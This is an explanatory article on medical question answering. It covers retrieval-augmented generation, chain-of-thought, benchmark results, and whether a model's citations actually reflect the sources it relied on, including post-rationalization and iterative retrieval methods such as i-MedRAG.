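# Medical question answering with retrieved documents and chain-of-thought: building it, and checking that the reasoning rests on its sources

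## What retrieval, chain-of-thought and grounding mean

Medical question answering is the use of computers to answer questions about health and disease, from exam questions on anatomy to a doctor's query about a drug dose. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can beat human experts on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Many medical systems first search a collection of documents and give the results to the model, which then reasons in writing and cites its sources so that a doctor or patient can check the answer. That check works only if the reasoning and citations are related to how the model reached its answer, and exam scores provide almost no evidence of that.

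### Stored knowledge and retrieval

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, and Jin, Wan and colleagues (2024) put the average at about 0.8 words in *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts the next token well. This also encodes a large amount of medicine in the parameters, so a model can use them alone to answer which deficiency causes scurvy. But this stored knowledge doesn't cover anything later than the training text, and nobody can look up which document a given answer came from. Models also produce false statements that read just like true ones, which researchers call hallucination.

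Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the standard remedy, searches for relevant text and places it in the model's input before the model answers. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simple medical version, MedRAG, in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but MedRAG's steps are still the basic steps of RAG.

1. Choose the documents. MedRAG used 23.9 million abstracts from PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers), 9,330 articles from the clinical reference StatPearls, 18 medical textbooks and Wikipedia.
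2. Split them into passages. An abstract stayed whole. Textbooks became chunks of at most 1,000 characters. Each StatPearls paragraph became a passage of its own, with the headings above it attached as a title, so that a paragraph about dosing did not lose the name of its subject.
3. Index the passages. A lexical index matches the words of the question against the words of each passage. A semantic index uses a neural network to turn every passage into a list of numbers, a vector, and does the same to the question; a large inner product between two vectors indicates related meaning, even where the wording differs. MedCPT, the biomedical network in MedRAG, learned this from 255 million clicks by PubMed users.
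4. Fetch the top *k* passages, the ones that score highest against the question. MedRAG took 32 by default and could merge the rankings of several search methods. The search saw only the question and never the multiple-choice options, since real patients do not arrive with four options attached.
5. Add the passages to the prompt, ahead of the question, and have the model answer.

Choosing *k*, the number of passages retrieved, involves a trade-off. With GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues found that accuracy on exam questions rose with *k* up to about 32 and could then fall, while eight passages or fewer could interfere with the model's stored knowledge. On research questions written from PubMed abstracts, one passage was enough for high accuracy, because the search ranked the right abstract first 79.6% of the time and further passages mostly added noise. Accuracy was lowest when the useful passage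 was in the middle of the input. Input length is less of a limit than it used to be. Thirty-two passages come to roughly 7,000 tokens, more than some models of 2024 could accept, whereas *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) lists several current models that accept about a million. Some systems also let the model search again after it has seen the first results.

Systems can add citations at different stages. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that write the answer first and then search for documents to support it. Other systems give the model retrieved passages before it answers but still add the citations afterwards, through a separate search. In both designs, the citations can't show where the answer came from, because they played no part in producing it. A system can also have the model write citations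 as part of the answer, in which case the cited passage may well be the one the model used, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Reasoning in writing

Chain-of-thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. At first users had to ask for it, which they could do by adding "Let's think step-by-step" to the end of a question. It helps because each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. For example, if the model has written that the patient is pregnant and that pregnancy rules out a certain antibiotic, it can use both facts when it picks a drug.

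Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that current models produce a chain-of-thought unprompted because developers have trained them to. Many of these reasoning models keep the chain-of-thought in a reasoning trace, separate from the visible response that the user reads. The provider may show or withhold the trace. A model with no separate channel puts its reasoning in the visible response. MedRAG worked this way, with a prompt that required one field for the step-by-step thinking and another for the chosen letter.

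A rationale is the explanation given to the reader to support an answer. It may repeat the reasoning trace, shorten it or differ from it. Jin and colleagues recommend chain-of-thought prompting by default for medical tasks, partly because an explanation helps clinicians verify the output. That is a good reason if the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. But a model can also reach an answer first and then write an argument for it, and a clinician who checks that argument learns little about the model. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier work in which models depended heavily on their chain-of-thought for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

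### What the test sets measure

Five test sets recur in this field. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, and the best method at the time answered 36.7% of its English questions correctly. *MedMCQA* (2022) added a much larger set from India. PubMedQA draws on research abstracts, and MMLU-Med is the biomedical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) made a harder set, *MedXpertQA*, because models were already scoring near the maximum on the older ones. They started with 37,543 questions, removed any that at least one of their basic screening models answered correctly in all four attempts, and had two language models reword the rest so that memorised wording would help less.

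| Test set | What it asks | Options | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | A patient's case from US licensing exams, then a question on diagnosis or management | 4 | 12,723 in English; 1,273 in the usual test portion |
| MedMCQA | Mostly single facts, from Indian medical entrance exams in 21 subjects | 4 | About 194,000 |
| MMLU-Med | Six subjects, among them anatomy, genetics and clinical knowledge | 4 | 1,089 |
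| PubMedQA | Whether a study's abstract supports the question the study asked | yes, no, maybe | 1,000 with expert labels; 500 in the test portion |
| MedXpertQA | Specialist and licensing-exam questions across 17 specialties | 10 (5 for questions with images) | 4,460, of which 2,455 are text only |

PubMedQA normally supplies an abstract with each question. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstract so that the system had to find the evidence itself, and they marked that version with an asterisk.

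In tests that Nananukul and Kejriwal ran in September 2026, the best models scored higher than human experts on MedQA (94.7% vs. 87%) and PubMedQA (81.6% vs. 78%), but lower on MedMCQA (83.8% vs. 90%). There is more room for improvement on MedXpertQA, where *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean score of about 24% across 61 models, though many of those models are small and none are from the second half of 2026.

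All of these numbers measure only the answer, not the reasoning. The grading program that Warner and colleagues wrote for multiple-choice questions strips out leftover thinking text before it looks for the chosen letter. That is sensible for grading answers, but it means a model gets the same mark whether it works through the case, recognises the answer among the options or remembers the question from its training data.

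Nananukul and Kejriwal tried to separate these routes. When they withheld the options and had another model grade the free-text answers, mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that drop probably reflects questions that become ambiguous without their options rather than lost competence, but every model fell by at least about 24 points. Memory seems to explain less. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone, yet for every model the largest group was the questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

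A right answer can also come with bad reasoning. In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether patients at an Indian hospital had rheumatoid arthritis. The best setup was right about 95% of the time, but specialists judged nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect. In one configuration, Gemini 2.0 Flash was given earlier patients' records and diagnosed all ten reviewed patients correctly, but specialists rated its reasoning fully correct for four of them. Ten patients is a very small sample, and the models are old. The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it looks, because 85% of the patients in the whole dataset had the disease, so a program that always diagnosed it would score well too.

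*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, with 500 questions for which medical experts wrote out the reasoning step by step. Experts rated the rationales of twelve models, and the scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 out of 1. The examples include flawed reasoning that reached the right answer and partly sound reasoning that reached a wrong one. The expert rating took about 62 hours, which partly explains why most benchmarks score only the chosen answer option. Xiong and colleagues also scored MedRAG only on its answers, and wrote that its rationales "remain to be evaluated". Jin and colleagues, in their primer for clinicians, would use multiple-choice tests only to screen out weak models.

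### Right, supported, relied on

People often call an answer from a RAG system "grounded" without distinguishing whether the answer is correct, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the model relied on that source when writing it. An answer can meet some of these conditions and not others.

Wallat and colleagues offer a definition that keeps them apart. Let *A* be the set of documents that the system retrieved, and let *s* be a statement in the response that cites a document *a*. The citation is faithful if

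- *a* belongs to *A*, so the system really did retrieve the document;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Membership in *A* rules out invented references. Most citation checks measure support. Researchers have mostly not studied the causal condition, which is much harder to test. None of the conditions requires the answer to be true. If a retrieved document is wrong and the model repeats it, the citation can be completely faithful even though the answer is false.

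Some papers use "faithfulness" for the second condition, a match between a statement and the cited text, while researchers who study explanations of model behaviour use it for whether an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. A high "faithfulness" score may therefore be no evidence of what the model used. From here on, *support* means that the cited passage states or entails the claim, and *reliance* means that the passage causally affected what the model wrote. A *faithful citation* has both support and reliance.

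Take the scurvy question again. Suppose the search for "Which deficiency causes scurvy?" returns two passages:

- Passage 1: "Scurvy results from a prolonged lack of vitamin C."
- Passage 2: "Oranges, peppers and broccoli are good sources of vitamin C."

The model answers "vitamin C deficiency" and adds a citation. The answer is correct however the model reached it, but the model may or may not have based it on the cited source.

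| How the response came about | Passage cited | Answer right | Support | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model took the answer from passage 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| The model answered from stored knowledge, then attached passage 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| The model answered from stored knowledge, then attached passage 2 because the words "vitamin C" occur in it | 2 | yes | no | no |

Only the top row is a faithful citation. A reader who opens passage 2 will see that it does not mention scurvy, provided they check the whole claim, that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, and not just the two words the citation is attached to. The user sees the same text in the top and middle rows, so they cannot tell the two apart by reading. Wallat and colleagues make this point using the capital of Germany as an example, and they call attaching a source to an answer the model already had "post-rationalization".

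In the scurvy example, the middle row does no harm, because the answer is right, the passage supports it, and the reader can confirm that it does. Post-rationalization can do harm when the model's stored knowledge and the documents disagree, for example because a guideline lowered a recommended dose after the model's training ended. A model that relies on its sources will give the new dose, while one that post-rationalizes will give the old dose and look for a passage that seems to agree, which it may find in an older document. Readers could not have detected this problem from the model's citations on easy questions. Wallat and colleagues add that medical documents can be so complex that even checking whether a passage supports an answer is difficult, and that misplaced trust in an answer can do serious damage in medicine. In their own experiment, on general-knowledge questions, up to 57%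 of citations appeared to be post-rationalized.

Reliance is hard to establish even in principle. In the scurvy case, the passage and the model's stored knowledge would each be enough to produce "vitamin C". If someone deletes passage 1 and the model still gives the same answer, that does not prove the model ignored the passage the first time. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is "somewhat abstract", and they propose testing its expected consequences. For instance, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach the same statement another way, from a different document or from memory. If it reaches the same statement another way, the visible response may not show the change.

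## Deciding whether a medical question needs retrieval

A model can answer a medical question immediately from stored knowledge, reason in writing first, or answer after the system searches for documents. Many medical systems search every time, which can cause errors because models don't reliably ignore irrelevant passages. Such a passage can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise have got right. Most of the evidence on whether searching helps comes from single-round retrieval, where the system searches once and the model then answers.

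### Where a standard pipeline loses its evidence

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts trace the evidence through a standard RAG pipeline, from search to response. The study used 100 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 long case questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each answered every question with and without retrieval, producing 800 responses. The pipeline used MedCPT to search the MedRAG collection and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, then added the top 16 passages to the prompt.

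Every question had a reference answer, split into statements. Of these, 1,925 were "must-have" statements, which a correct answer can't leave out. The experts made 80,502 judgements of four kinds:

- whether each retrieved passage supported each must-have statement (30,800 judgements);
- which retrieved passages, if any, each reference in a response came from (26,032);
- whether each statement in the responses was true (15,970);
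- whether each response covered each must-have statement (7,700).

A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partly. About 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages were. All 16 together supported only a third of the must-have statements. Fewer passages were relevant for the exam-style questions (15%) than for the patients' questions (28%). Kim and colleagues attribute this to the long histories in the exam-style questions, which cause the search to match details that have little to do with the answer.

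The models then had to pick out the useful passages, and they did this badly. In the table, precision is the share of cited passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the model cited.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of evidence selection | 41% | 43% |
| Recall of evidence selection | 49% | 28% |
| Responses without a false statement, before and after adding retrieval | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
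| Change in the share of statements that were true | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in responses that covered every must-have statement | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Change in the share of must-have statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

The losses in the lower rows are small. On 200 questions, a six-point loss is 12 responses and a one-point loss is two. The models also generated responses with some randomness, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). So the study is good evidence that this pipeline brought no overall benefit, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

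Retrieval helped when a passage supported a must-have statement and the model cited that passage. Llama's coverage of such statements rose from 50.5% without documents to 56.9% with them, and GPT-4o's rose from 68.2% to 71.7%. When no passage supported the statement, Llama's coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8%, which means it left out points it had made without documents. The passages seem to have narrowed its answers to what the search found.

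Some of the errors can be traced to the retrieved text. GPT-4o called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal without documents but abnormal with them, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that didn't apply to the case. Asked about the safest amount of Advil to take at once, it answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as their standard dose. When a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her.

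### True claims with useless citations

Kim and colleagues also sorted the statements by the kind of source they cited, and checked how many in each group were true.

| The statement cites | GPT-4o: true | Llama-3.1-8B: true |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| A reference the model supplied itself | 96.4% | 85.0% |

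GPT-4o's statements were about as likely to be true when the cited passage was irrelevant as when it was relevant. Few of its statements were wrong, but 59% of the retrieved passages it cited supported nothing essential to the answer. Checking its statements against a textbook therefore doesn't show whether its citations are good, and an irrelevant citation is little evidence that a claim is false. An irrelevant citation is a stronger sign of error in Llama's answers.

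The natural explanation is post-rationalization, with GPT-4o attaching passages to facts it already knew, but Kim and colleagues did not test reliance, so this remains a guess. Their relevance label records whether a passage supports some must-have statement for the question, not whether it supports the particular claim that cites it. An "irrelevant" passage might therefore support the side remark it is attached to, and a "relevant" one might not support its sentence. The 95.2% figure shows that a statement can be true without useful evidence behind it, but counting unsupported claims requires checking each claim against the passage it cites, which automated tools now attempt.

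Although the models were given 16 retrieved passages, they also cited references that the search had not returned. These accounted for 10.2% of GPT-4o's references and 37.8% of Llama's. Of these, the researchers could not find 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's online, and many of the missing ones had made-up titles or authors. The missing references were a little over 1% of all GPT-4o's references and about 29% of all Llama's. A system can easily catch this kind of error by rejecting any reference that isn't on the list of retrieved documents. That check would also reject genuine references that a model recalls from training, which seems an acceptable loss in medicine.

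### Filtering the passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the pipeline without retraining the search tool or the model that answers. Their version works like this:

1. The model answers the question step by step, without documents.
2. The system searches with that response instead of the original question. A long case history shrinks to the details that matter, and a vague question gains the medical terms it lacked.
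3. A filter reads each retrieved passage alongside the question and discards the passage if it contains no supporting evidence.
4. The model answers again, using the passages that are left.

The filter needed training, because GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages when the researchers prompted it to do the job. A Llama-3.1-8B model that they trained on 3,200 of the experts' labels kept 66%, but only 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. Searching with the model's response raised the share of relevant passages on MedQA from 13% to 32%, as judged by the filter rather than the experts.

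The combined pipeline was tested on up to 500 questions from each of five test sets, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval | With the repaired pipeline | Gain for Llama | Gain for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 76.2% | +9.0 | none (already 92.2%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 73.8% | 80.0% | +6.2 | none (already 93.0%) |
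| MMLU-Pro, medical subjects | 62.0% | 63.1% | +1.1, not significant | none (already 86.4%) |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 64.8% | +12.0 | +3.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 21.8% | +8.2 | +6.6 |

These are the best results from six settings of *k*, so they slightly overstate what the method would achieve in practice, where *k* has to be chosen in advance. Part of the largest gain also came from ordinary retrieval, which with 32 passages had already raised Llama's score on MedMCQA from 52.8% to 62.0%. On MedQA the repair mattered much more, because ordinary retrieval lowered Llama's score at every setting. Changing the search tool had less effect, and neither a lexical search (BM25) nor a newer semantic one consistently beat MedCPT. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports consistent results. In its tests on MedQA with a collection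 of textbooks, the best setup combined semantic search with a rewritten query and a second model that re-ranked the results.

Searching with the model's own answer carries a risk that accuracy scores don't show. If the first answer names the wrong disease, the search will tend to return passages about that disease, and the model may cite them to support its mistake. Even when the first answer is right, the documents arrive only after the model has answered, which encourages post-rationalization. Builders who use this step could also search with the original question, so that at least some of the evidence doesn't depend on the model's first answer.

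### Results with other models and harder questions

Some 2026 studies use models as old as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which date from 2024. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of that generation on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four document collections. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval lowered Mistral-7B's average score from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection. It mostly changed the two largest models' scores by no more than a couple of points. Passages from Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site, often did about as well as PubMed abstracts, which suggests that the models got little medical knowledge from either.

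The same researchers also picked 100 research questions that another language model judged answerable from the search results. With the retrieved passages, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 41% to 66%, but Qwen2.5-72B fell from 38% to 35%. Adding 20 unrelated documents then lowered Llama's score to 26%, well below its score with no documents. The direction of these results is easier to trust than their size, because the researchers report 83.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA without retrieval, while Kim and colleagues measured 67.2% for the same model.

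Newer models gain very little from retrieval on standard exams, mainly because they have little left to gain. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scores 95.84% on MedQA without any documents. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) added retrieval to GPT-5 on dermatology exam questions and gained 0.3 points. They also wrote questions from case reports published after the models' training had ended, which the models couldn't have memorised. On these, GPT-5 gained 3.4 points and the weaker Gemma 3 gained 22.7. The study's design favours retrieval, because the system could search up to three times and the results count only the questions for which it rated its evidence sufficient, about 45% of the total.

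*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its 639 questions come from published reports of unusual cases in which doctors had exhausted the options in standard guidelines and had to try something else. The model had to write the next step in its own words. The researchers changed the patients' details and the wording so that a question didn't simply repeat its report, and physicians checked every question. For each question, the system searched 53,617 case reports once and gave the model up to five of them.

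| Questions | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology exams (Chanda and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Recent dermatology cases (Chanda and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| | Gemma 3 | 37.5% | 60.2% |
| Unusual cases (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 82.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 76.7% |
| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 74.0% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 72.6% |

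The collection always contained the report that the question came from. A doctor with an unusual patient may not have a matching report to retrieve, so these gains are close to the best case. Even when the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the right report directly, it answered only 89.8% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.2 also drafted the questions and graded the answers, although physicians agreed with 93 of the 100 grades they reviewed.

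The bottom row of the table suggests that model age isn't the main reason the studies' results differ. Llama 3.3 70B is about as old as the models that gained nothing in the study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, yet here it gained almost 28 points. The questions and the collection were different, though. Few models could answer these questions from memory, and the collection contained the answers. The search tool matters too. The best one that Lee and colleagues tried put the right report among its top five results 83% of the time, while MedCPT did so 41% of the time. Kim and colleagues used MedCPT when they found that only 22% of passages were relevant, so another collection or search method might well give a different figure.

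Two other comparisons involve recent models but provide weaker evidence about retrieval itself. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) compared a system that searches eye-care guidelines with several GPT models on hard questions. The system scored higher than GPT-5.4 on accuracy (0.66 vs. 0.53) but lower on completeness (0.05 vs. 0.11), similar to the narrowing that Kim and colleagues saw in Llama. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Products differ in much more than whether they search, so that result can't show that searching caused the weaker performance.

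GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest model that any of these studies tested both with and without documents, so the finding that retrieval adds little on exams and a lot on unusual cases has some support from recent models. The figures for how badly models select passages, how often they invent references and how far 20 unrelated documents lower their scores all come from 2024 models, and current models may well do better.

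### Reasons to retrieve when accuracy doesn't rise

Exam scores don't reflect most of the benefit of retrieval, because exam questions have settled answers that appear in many textbooks, while drug information and clinical guidelines keep changing. A model can't work out the dose of a drug by reasoning alone if that drug is missing from its training data. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs.

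Doctors also need sources they can check. Chanda and colleagues reasoned that equal accuracy with traceable sources is already an improvement, so they tested whether accuracy with retrieval was at most one point lower than without it. All five of their models met this standard. Their argument would be reasonable if the sources were good, but a citation to an irrelevant passage gives the doctor nothing to check and makes the answer look better supported than it is.

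### Letting the model decide

If retrieval helps on some questions and not on others, the obvious design is to search only when the model is unsure. Kim and colleagues suggest something like this as a long-term goal. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested it with Qwen2.5-32B, another model of 2024. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without documents, and the system reads off the probability it gave to each option. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two highest probabilities. The margin is

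*m* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

If *m* is at or above a chosen threshold, the system keeps the answer. If it is lower, the system retrieves five documents and the model answers again.

Using confidence to decide whether to retrieve works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. She and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1, and chance scores 0.5.

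| Test set | Without retrieval | Always retrieving | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical subjects | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

The model's confidence was informative on the two sets where retrieval hardly mattered, but not on MedXpertQA, where retrieval added 11.2 points. The researchers tried four other signals, including asking the model to rate its own certainty and checking whether it gave the same answer five times. None did much better than chance on MedXpertQA. Even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results, the best choice was to retrieve for every question.

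A score of 14.8% on ten-option questions is close to guessing, and when a model is guessing, its confidence can hardly show which answers are right. Confidence was also a poor guide for stronger models. Among five newer ones, Qwen3.7-Plus did best on MedXpertQA, with 57.5% of answers right and an AUROC of 0.614. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 41% right with an AUROC of 0.408, which means its wrong answers tended to carry more confidence than its right ones. She et al. did not measure whether retrieval helped these five models. They advise retrieving by default unless someone has checked the confidence signal on the kind of question the system will face. Retrieval can also do harm, so that default is worth testing too, and Kim et al. recommend using a small validation set.

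A system can also decide by the type of question instead of the model's confidence. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) does this for mental health, where the need for documents depends on whether the reply has to, for example, explain a condition, suggest ways of coping or keep someone safe. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of declining. Before any search, its classifier sorts questions into those the system can answer, those it should answer with advice to see a professional, and those it should refuse, such as which drugs a patient should take. The classifier recognised every question in the last group but was only 65% accurate on the others. The test had just 109 questions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the old model used as the classifier, had also helped to write and label them.

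### Skipping the reasoning

Written reasoning also takes time and money, and some questions don't need it. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe selective chain-of-thought, in which a single prompt tells the model to decide first whether a question requires reasoning. If it does, the model writes out its steps and then answers. If the question only asks for a fact, such as whether a drug treats a certain disease, the model answers directly. They compared this with reasoning on every question, using two small models and no retrieval. Their test sets included HeadQA, which comes from Spanish exams for health professions.

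| Test set | Model | Accuracy, always reasoning → selective | Change in tokens | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% → 68.0% | +1% | −19% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% → 71.7% | −19% | −18% |
| MedQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% → 64.0% | −8% | −29% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% → 54.6% | −14% | −16% |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% → 56.7% | −3% | −26% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% → 52.7% | −23% | −23% |
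| PubMedQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% → 72.8% | +7% | −13% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% → 72.8% | −47% | −45% |

Selective reasoning was faster every time, but accuracy fell slightly in six of the eight rows. The one large gain, for Qwen on HeadQA, was 14 questions out of 244 and could be luck. When the researchers fixed the length of Qwen's reasoning, accuracy peaked at around 200 to 300 words and then declined. Their main comparison doesn't include a model that always answers directly, so it can't show how much reasoning helped. Results from two small 2024 models are also weak evidence about current reasoning models.

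A question that needs no reasoning may still need a search. The maximum daily dose of a drug is a fact, so with selective chain-of-thought the model would state it without reasoning first. But doses change, a wrong one can injure a patient, and a single passage from the current label would let a doctor confirm the answer in seconds. A long case that depends on basic physiology can require careful reasoning but no search, since searching on the patient's history may return 16 irrelevant passages.

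## Alternating between searching and reasoning

One MedQA question describes a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer who hears ringing in his ears a week after his first chemotherapy. A test confirms hearing loss, and the question asks how the drug that caused it attacks the cancer. The drug is cisplatin, which cross-links DNA, but its name isn't in the question. A search using the question's words will tend to find passages about bladder cancer or hearing loss. The passage needed to answer it, on how cisplatin works, shares few words with the question.

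In many patient cases, a system that recommends treatment has to work out the diagnosis before it can look up treatments, so a single search at the start comes too early. The system can instead search, reason about the results, and then search for whatever is still missing. This raises accuracy on long patient cases, but it multiplies the computation required, and a mistake in one round can make the next search look for the wrong thing.

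### Interleaving search with a chain-of-thought

The method comes from work on general knowledge. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, use the example of a roller coaster called Lost Gravity and the country it was made in. The Wikipedia text on the ride doesn't give the country. A system first has to find out that a company called Mack Rides built it, and then look up the company. Their procedure, IRCoT, does this one sentence at a time:

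1. Search with the question and keep the top few paragraphs.
2. Show the model the question, the paragraphs collected so far and its reasoning so far. Keep only the first new sentence it writes.
3. Search with that sentence and add the results to the collection, up to 15 paragraphs in all.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a sentence contains "answer is:" or the model has written eight sentences.
5. Start again with the question and the collected paragraphs, and have the model answer from those.

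With GPT-3, IRCoT retrieved 11 to 23 percentage points more of the necessary paragraphs than a single search, across four sets of multi-step questions. Answers improved by 7 to 13 points on three of the sets. On the fourth, retrieval improved by 21 points but answers didn't improve, probably because GPT-3 could already supply the facts without retrieval. Trivedi and colleagues also read the reasoning chains for 40 questions from each set. Compared with a single search, IRCoT halved the number of chains with a factual error on one set and cut it by 40% on another.

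Trivedi and colleagues found that step 5 worked better than taking the answer from the earlier reasoning, even though the model has usually reached an answer by then. The step also helps with grounding, because the model has the source paragraphs in its input when it writes the final answer.

### i-MedRAG step by step

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions*, brought iterative retrieval to medicine with i-MedRAG, a successor to MedRAG. Instead of using a sentence of reasoning for the next search, as IRCoT does, the model in i-MedRAG writes complete follow-up questions, and an ordinary RAG system answers each one.

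The builder chooses the number of rounds *m*, the number of queries per round *n*, and the number of passages per query *N*. Let *Q* be the medical question, *R* the search tool and *D* the document collection. *P* is the probability that the model assigns to a text, and argmax picks the text with the highest probability. The history *H* starts empty.

1. In round *i*, the model reads the question and the history, works out what is missing, and writes *n* queries:
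 (*q*ᵢ₁, …, *q*ᵢₙ) = argmax *P*(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ | *Q*, inst′, *H*),
 where inst′ is the instruction to write queries.
2. For each query, the search tool returns *N* passages: {*d*ᵢⱼ} = *R*(*q*ᵢⱼ; *D*).
3. The model answers the query with the help of those passages:
 *a*ᵢⱼ = argmax *P*(*a* | *q*ᵢⱼ, inst, {*d*ᵢⱼ}),
 where inst is the instruction to answer.
4. The system adds the pair (*q*ᵢⱼ, *a*ᵢⱼ) to *H* and drops the passages.
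5. After *m* rounds, the model answers the original question from the history:
 *A* = argmax *P*(*A* | *Q*, inst, *H*).

The model writes all the queries of a round together, so they can't use each other's answers. Only the next round can.

Xiong and colleagues show how this worked on the bladder cancer question, using GPT-3.5 and one query per round. Neoadjuvant chemotherapy is given before the main treatment, usually surgery.

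| Round | Follow-up query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the neoadjuvant drug for this cancer work? | The passages don't say |
| 2 | What side effects do these drugs have? | Suppressed bone marrow, painful and frequent urination, skin inflammation, illness with granulomatous infections |
| 3 | Which of these drugs can cause this kind of hearing loss? | Cisplatin |
| 4 | How does cisplatin work? | It binds platinum to DNA and cross-links the strands |

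The first two rounds achieved little. The third identified the drug from its side effect, and the model could then ask a question answered directly in a textbook. It correctly chose "cross-linking of DNA". Without any documents, GPT-3.5 had wrongly chosen the generation of free radicals. With a single search, it replied that it couldn't determine the answer because neither the question nor the passages named the drug.

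### Accuracy and cost

The researchers searched textbooks and StatPearls with MedCPT, and chose *m* and *n* on 100 questions that they kept apart from the test.

| Test set | Model | Chain-of-thought, no search | One search (MedRAG) | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-3.5 | 65.0% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| MMLU-Med | GPT-3.5 | 72.9% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
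| | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% | 78.1% | 78.4% |

Compared with a single search, i-MedRAG answered about 39 more MedQA questions correctly with GPT-3.5 and about 90 more with Llama, out of 1,273. On MMLU-Med, the gain was about four questions out of 1,089 for each model. The published version of Xiong and colleagues' paper still gives two figures for Llama on MedQA, 73.61% in its table and 75.02% in its text. The table's figure is probably right, because it matches the average and the improvement printed beside it. That improvement is 13.72% relative to chain-of-thought alone, or 8.9 percentage points.

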